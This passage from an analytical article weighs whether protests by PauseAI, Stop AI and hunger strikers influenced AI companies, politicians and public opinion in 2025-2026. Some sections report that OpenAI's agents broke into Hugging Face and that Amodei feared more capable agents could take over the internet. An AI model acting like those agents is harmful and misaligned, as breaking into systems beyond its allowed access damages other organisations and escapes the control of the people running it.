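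The findings conflict mainly on whether extreme tactics reduce support for the protesters' cause. Feinberg and his colleagues and the preprint found that they did, while Simpson's experiments and the two in the magazine found no drop in support. Differences in the tactics, the causes or the questions asked could explain this, but nobody has yet shown which does.

Moderates can benefit only if people have heard of both groups and can tell them apart. Suppose PauseAI gains 4 points among people who know about Stop AI's blockades, but only one in ten people who have heard of PauseAI know about the blockades. The average gain is then 0.4 points. Simpson and colleagues thought the gain might be larger if the moderates openly distanced themselves from the radicals, as PauseAI US has done. They also warned that opponents could erase the gain by persuading the public that the two groups are one.

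### What to expect from a hunger strike, a march and a blockade

These findings suggest that a lone hunger striker outside an AI company has little chance of winning a large concession. The share price research gives some reason for hope, because media coverage mattered more clearly than the number of protesters, and one striker can get as much coverage as a march. The boycott research suggests that a company is most likely to give way when its reputation has just suffered, and past concessions were often small. A striker asking for a meeting or a public statement therefore has a better chance than one asking a company to stop its work. A striker who harms nobody else should also provoke less anger than a blockade, though none of these experiments tested a hunger strike. It is fairly safe to predict that the company will carry on developing AI, but predicting whether the public will sympathise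 with the striker or think them odd is close to guessing.

A march of 400 is about half the size of the average Tea Party rally and roughly 0.05% of San Francisco's population. Taken literally, the rainfall study implies that a march that size would be worth about 0.9 points of the local vote. That figure is unreliable because many of the marchers live elsewhere and no party on the ballot represents them. The mechanism is a better guide. The march will probably change nothing unless it leaves behind local groups that recruit and lobby. If it does, it could matter a year or two later, though a company would see no sign of that on the day.

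The safest prediction about a blockade is that it will make the protesters less popular, which is what several experiments on different causes found. They may lose less support than people who block a road, because locking OpenAI's entrance delays its employees rather than thousands of drivers. A blockade could plausibly help lawful groups a little, but the evidence is divided and the effect may not last. It could either raise or lower support for regulating AI. A more useful test would be to tell people about a blockade at an AI company, a march there, or neither, and ask them a month later what they think of PauseAI and of a pause.

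## What the protests have changed so far

By the autumn of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all said that companies might need to slow AI development. Protesters had been telling them so since 2023. But other events could also have changed the executives' minds, and several happened in quick succession that summer.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July | Hundreds march to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in San Francisco |
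| 14 July | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind calls for an American AI watchdog |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its agents broke into Hugging Face |
| By 28 July | Employees of rival companies publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| Early September | Two members of Congress propose a ban on superintelligence |
| 8 September | Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic makes news |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei of Anthropic calls for slower development |
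| 17 September | Stop the AI Race marches to San Francisco's City Hall |

The September march cannot explain Amodei's essay, which came out five days earlier. The July march preceded nearly everything else in the table, but so did years of warnings from researchers. Better evidence would be a statement from an executive or employee that a protest influenced them, or a change that nothing else explains.

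### Whether executives responded to the protesters

In September 2025, PauseAI told its supporters it hoped that month's hunger strikes, which it did not organise, would bring Hassabis and Amodei out to explain why they were still racing. Neither man is reported to have come out. The companies have also said little to journalists. The Los Angeles Times asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta for comment in July 2026, and none replied. KALW's *Protestors gathered in San Francisco ahead of Anthropic's IPO this week* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately answer the local radio station when Stop AI's members sang outside its offices two days before its share listing. No executive seems to have named a protest as a reason for changing course.

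That silence is weak evidence that the protests had no influence, because an executive who credited a hunger strike would invite another. Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that the protests influenced a company, and a 10% chance that an influenced company would admit it. The lack of an admission should lower the first estimate only to about 28%. But the protesters wanted public promises, which a company could not hide, and no chief executive has promised a conditional pause.

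### Hassabis's answer at Davos

Hassabis came closest to supporting a pause in January 2026, four months after Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted outside his office. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate for a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing, to give regulators and society time to catch up. "I think so," he replied, as quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He added that he had long dreamed of scientists working together as AGI came near. Stop the AI Race cites his answer on its website, Financial Express noted in July.

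Trazzi had asked for a promise about what DeepMind itself would do, but Hassabis said he would probably advocate a pause if everyone were already willing. In the same interview he said a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be no use without worldwide agreement on at least some minimum standards. He evidently did not think that agreement was close.

Hassabis held much of this view before the hunger strikes began. In February 2025 he said that the need for rules was growing as AGI approached and that "it has to be international", according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). He was not the only executive at Davos to say something similar. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reports that AI leaders there said it would probably be better for everyone if they slowed down.

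The protesters may deserve some credit for the question, which closely resembled Trazzi's demand, and Hassabis might never have given his answer if nobody had asked. But Chang could also have thought of it without them. People had been arguing about a pause since the open letter of March 2023, and an interviewer has an obvious reason to add "if everyone else did too", because otherwise the executive will simply say that rivals would overtake him.

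Hassabis probably began working on his next proposal before the San Francisco march, although its timing suggests a stronger link to the protests. The march reached Google DeepMind's office on Saturday 11 July, and on the following Tuesday he proposed an American standards body. Companies would share new models with it 30 days before launch, and if it found major risks, the leading laboratories could coordinate a slowdown. Only one working day separated the march from his post, and Semafor connects the proposal to "Plan A", a plan by influential researchers for international collaboration and a coordinated delay, which had already come out. Hassabis also wrote that "cautious optimism" was the right strategy, a more hopeful message than the marchers'.

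### Amodei's essay and the break-in at Hugging Face

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* summarises his two reasons as AI's growing ability to build better AI and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also admitted that Anthropic had had similar but less serious incidents.

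His plan had three steps. Anthropic would first give outside evaluators desks, badges and company laptops, and let them publish their findings without its editorial control. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, which would require an exemption from American antitrust law. Finally, democracies would negotiate with authoritarian governments, perhaps over a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that only the first step commits Anthropic to act alone, and that letting outsiders watch the work does not slow it.

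This falls short of the conditional pause that the marchers wanted. Amodei did not propose to stop training, and he wanted to slow down only as much as the American lead over China allowed, as Qubit's *Az Anthropic vezére szerint ideje globálisan lassítani az AI-fejlesztéseket* (2026) explains. The evaluators partly match the demand for independent auditors that PauseAI's marchers made in February. But with no pause in place, they can't do the job the marchers wanted auditors to do, which was to check that companies were keeping to one.

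The other executives quickly agreed. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would admit evaluators too and that pacing had been a major subject inside the company in recent weeks, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk endorsed the essay. He thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little for protesters who fear self-improvement, because it happens inside a company before any release.

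The incidents explain OpenAI's behaviour much better than the marches do. SMARTmania's *Šéf Anthropicu varuje* reports that after the break-in OpenAI suspended the training run for its largest planned model, locked away the weights of the model responsible and tightened the security of its research systems. Each measure addresses something that went wrong in July. A company trying to satisfy protesters would more likely have made a statement about treaties or the AI race. The break-in gave OpenAI every reason to take these steps, and the march alone would have given it almost none.

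Amodei's reasons for writing his essay are harder to separate. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, gives three reasons why September was a good time for it: Coxon's resignation had brought worries about safety into the mainstream, a series of hacks had made the danger look real, and the two leading American companies were far enough ahead that slowing down need not give China the lead. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, is more cynical and describes existential risk as marketing for Anthropic. The company was preparing to sell shares at the time, and a company that asks for limits on everyone can look responsible while protecting its own position. However, telling investors that your main product should improve more slowly is an unusual way to attract them. Under either explanation, the protests could have contributed to the essay only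 indirectly, by influencing employees such as Coxon or the wider public.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned to legislation, which many protesters had been demanding. He set out five elements he thought any effective law should contain, and opposed a broad federal override of state AI laws. But he began by arguing that the size of the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern AI, which is a reason to keep building it carefully. The blogger thezvi replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that even Anthropic's standard of good practice was "woefully inadequate" and that the company was still racing towards superintelligence, and most of the protesters outside its offices would agree.

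### The staff letter

"Pacing the Frontier", a letter signed by AI company employees, asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing development, so that society would have "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). It did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Fortune that "they don’t want a pause". Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, was struck that employees of such bitter rivals had agreed on anything.

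If the protesters had won these employees over, the letter might have been closer to the protesters' demand. The protests could still have had a weaker influence. Stop the AI Race marched past three of the companies about two and a half weeks before the letter appeared and kept up a daily presence at Anthropic that month. However, OpenAI disclosed the break-in only a week before the letter. Collecting more than a thousand signatures across competing companies probably takes longer than a week, and possibly longer than two and a half weeks, so the organisers may well have started before both the march and the disclosure.

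The news from Hugging Face may have persuaded some people to sign the July letter quickly, but much of the alarm came later. thezvi wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* in August that many people had grown far more worried as they learned more about the hack. The hack therefore explains Amodei's September essay better than it explains the July letter. No signatory seems to have credited the march or the vigil.

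### Coxon and other people who resigned

Coxon had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the protesters' main targets. He said that people building these systems "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, publicly replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. Both men worked with people who discussed the danger, so they didn't need the protests to learn about it.

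Researchers had also resigned over such worries when no one was holding a vigil outside their offices. Daniel Kokotajlo gave up a high salary at OpenAI because he disliked where AI development was heading. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, told his colleagues that the world was "in peril" from several connected crises, including AI, as Morgan reports. Coxon may have passed the protesters outside Anthropic that summer, and perhaps they made it a little harder for him to stay. There is much better evidence that he influenced them. He made news around the world, PauseAI's sign-ups rose sharply that week, and in November he spoke at a rally outside his old office.

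The protesters could still be right that employees are the companies' weak point. Amodei wrote in November that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had persuaded them. He claimed that the other companies almost always took more interest in a practice after a few candidates cited it. This account is favorable to Anthropic, but a company competing for a small number of specialists has good reason to care why they turn it down.

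Maxime Fournes of PauseAI Global wants to use that weakness. According to Real Media, he does not expect the companies to respond to lobbying, so he encourages whistleblowers and wants the public to see working in AI as antisocial. The companies would notice if talented people began turning down jobs and said this was why, but nobody outside the companies knows how many have done so.

### Customers and Anthropic's share listing

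The boycott of ChatGPT remains the best example of financial pressure, since Altman offered to amend OpenAI's Pentagon contract while customers were leaving. But most of those customers were angry about the Pentagon and Donald Trump, so campaigners can learn little from the boycott about whether customers would leave over the risk of extinction.

It is harder to tell whether the protests affected Anthropic's share listing. The company was worth about $1.7 trillion after its first day of trading, Katsuyama reports. In September the Wall Street Journal had reported that it was seeking $2 trillion, so a campaigner could point to a 15% shortfall. But KALW had reported an expected value of over $1 trillion, and by that standard the listing did very well. Neither comparison measures the effect of a protest, because investors also had to consider the company's profits, its competitors and the state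 of the stock market. The buyers of the $81 billion in new shares had committed their money before the crowd gathered on the day of the listing.

In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "existential risks to humanity" and discussed possible changes to its policies to keep people in control, according to IBTimes UK. The warnings may not have been a response to the protesters with "Ban RSI" placards, because American law requires a company selling shares to the public to disclose its important risks. Investors who bought shares after reading the warnings were also unlikely to be swayed by placards with the same message.

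### Public opinion

Americans became more worried about AI before most of these protests took place. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who said the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023, then hardly moved, with 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. The jump came in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when PauseAI was either very new or did not yet exist. Pew's 2025 survey was done in June, before the hunger strikes, so these figures cannot show whether the later protests changed anyone's mind.

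Newspapers and broadcasters in several countries covered the few hunger strikers and the jailing of Wynd Kaufmyn. But Gazetteer SF describes the coverage of Stop AI as scattered and says the group has struggled to gain traction in San Francisco, despite a growing outcry over data centres and the risks of AI. That outcry does not depend on the protest groups. At several American graduation ceremonies in 2026, students booed speakers who told them AI was inevitable, including the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

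Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK said a session at Brixton tube station in London was the easiest leafleting his group had ever done, because someone came up to talk every few minutes. Many wanted to discuss schools or sloppy work at the office, and those who brought up AI killing everyone were mostly younger. Miller's group was benefiting from the news rather than creating it.

### What brought in 681 volunteers

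PauseAI's sign-ups show how hard it is to divide the credit. The number of new volunteers doubled to about 100 a week after the Hugging Face incident, then reached 681 in the week of Coxon's warning, according to Formosa Deportiva. If 100 a week was normal by then, about 580 of those sign-ups were extra.

Coxon may not have brought in all 581. PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week, and Amodei published his essay on the Saturday. The total alone doesn't show which of these brought people in.

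PauseAI could better estimate how many sign-ups the protests caused by comparing places. Suppose that the three cities with protests accounted for 30 of its 100 new volunteers in a normal week and 240 of the 681 in Coxon's week. Sign-ups everywhere else would have risen from 70 to 441, or 6.3 times their usual level. At the same rate, the three cities would have had 189 sign-ups without any protests. The protests would then account for the other 51, or about 7% of the week's total.

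Even that estimate might be too high, since people in London, Paris and Berlin may follow AI news more closely than people elsewhere. It could also be too low if pictures of the protests persuaded people in other places to join. The protests may have gone well because Coxon had frightened people, in which case he deserves part of the credit for the 51 too.

A second question is what would have happened to those people if PauseAI had not existed. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes borrow the phrase "moment of the whirlwind" from the writers Mark and Paul Engler to describe a sudden surge of public interest that only an existing movement can use. Someone alarmed by Coxon in September could find a group with meetings, local organisers and a petition to sign. Earlier protests had helped build that group, even if they did not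 cause the surge.

How much this matters depends on how many of the 681 stay. If one in ten were still active three months later, the week would have added about 68 volunteers. Fournes also said that many existing volunteers had suddenly decided to give far more of their time. That may matter more, because existing volunteers already know how to do things like run a meeting.

### Congress and San Francisco's City Hall

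In early September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence and halt the development of advanced models until a new federal regulator existed. Companies that evaded the ban could face liquidation, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill is far closer to what the protesters want than anything a chief executive has suggested. Holly Elmore's group, PauseAI US, tries to connect the public with lawmakers, so it may have helped create an audience for the bill. Neither sponsor seems to have credited it or any other protest group, however.

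A bill from two members is also far from becoming law. After Amodei's essay, Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and later said he wanted the companies to police themselves. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance. Protesters at Anthropic in November told Katsuyama they hoped for support from both parties in the new Congress.

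Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February 2026 that she agreed with the group's position but wanted to see more public support. Da Rui and Fournes take this as evidence that a visible movement could free sympathetic politicians to act. But it is one politician's remark, and asking for more public support can also be a polite way to avoid acting. The parliamentarians who signed PauseAI's letter about Gemini 2.5 are better evidence that organised voters can get politicians to act, though signing a letter takes less courage than voting against an industry.

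It is unclear whether San Francisco's mayor or any supervisor replied to the September march. Only dozens of people took part, so an official could have ignored it without much risk. Stop AI had started turning its attention to City Hall before the march, with a vigil there in late 2025. Kaufmyn's sentence ordered her to stay away from OpenAI, which gave her another reason to go elsewhere, but the group had begun to change direction before she was sentenced.

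Kaufmyn hopes to convince all the supervisors, especially the board's president, Rafael Mandelman. She knows him from City College, where she taught while he was on the governing board, and he once came to a party for her divorce. Their acquaintance might get her a meeting, but he would need other reasons to challenge the city's richest new companies. Stop AI is also still protesting against those companies directly. In November its members were on the ground in front of Anthropic's doors again, and Guido Reichstadter told the crowd that the protest was "the first step in mobilizing the mass collective action".

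### The best case for the protests, and the best case against

The protesters' case begins with how little they have spent. PauseAI says it has used less than $600,000 since 2023, while the pro-AI political funds launched in 2025 started with more than $100 million. Even a small chance of affecting a decision about superintelligence could justify that spending. Such influence would be hard to trace, since an executive might soften his position because his children asked him about the protester outside, and never say so publicly.

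The protesters can also claim to have made other people's actions more useful, in ways that no security breach could have. Trazzi had a specific demand ready when Hassabis said "I think so", so he could quote the answer back at him and ask for a commitment. Coxon could address a crowd in November because somebody had organised one.

Sceptics can reply that it is easy to claim influence when nobody can trace it. Hassabis wanted international rules before the hunger strikes, and OpenAI suspended its training run because its agents had attacked another company. The employees had read the same research as the protesters, and the investors bought the shares. The companies went on building more capable models, and none of them met the demand made at the largest San Francisco marches. Without the protests since 2023, the events in the table would probably have been much the same, apart from the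 two marches. But without the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had no obvious reason to suspend its training run, and Amodei would have had only one of his two reasons.

The sceptics have the stronger case about the protests' effect on companies' decisions. Their case is weaker about the effect on the movement, because somebody had to create the groups that frightened people joined in September. Whether creating those groups was worthwhile depends mostly on what the new volunteers achieve and how much harm the protests have done.

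### What the protests have cost

The protests have done very little harm to the companies, which have lost some working time and some customers and had some embarrassing headlines. The protesters have borne most of the hardship. Trazzi fainted, Kaufmyn went to jail, and Miller suspended his doctorate at Oxford to run PauseAI's British branch.

Stop AI suffered the most. Reichstadter had left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, according to Morgan, and Sam Kirchner vanished that November. Friends said that Kirchner had been under great stress and could not stop thinking that AI might harm his sister. The group cancelled at least one protest at OpenAI and spent months rebuilding, with members of Extinction Rebellion as mentors. It also began to talk less about doom. Matthew Hall, its new leader, had concluded that people who are too frightened "just kind of shut down". Talking less about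 doom will probably help the group recruit. Hall had been moving the group in that direction before Kirchner disappeared, and Kirchner had apparently resented the change.

A few protesters' tactics can also damage the reputation of the rest. Fournes expects disruptive action to provoke "an immune response" from society. In September 2026 somebody smashed windows at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, and at a nearby software company, and left graffiti reading "burn the data centers". No report has linked the vandals to any of the groups that protest at AI companies, but a company that wanted to discredit those groups would have little reason to distinguish them from the vandals.

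Protests also take time that people could spend in other ways. If 300 people each spend four hours at a march, that is 1,200 hours, or about seven months of full-time work. They could instead write 1,200 careful letters to politicians like Bricmont, who had said she needed to hear from the public. But many of them would not write any, because marching is more fun than writing letters, and some people may write to a politician only after meeting others at a march who do.
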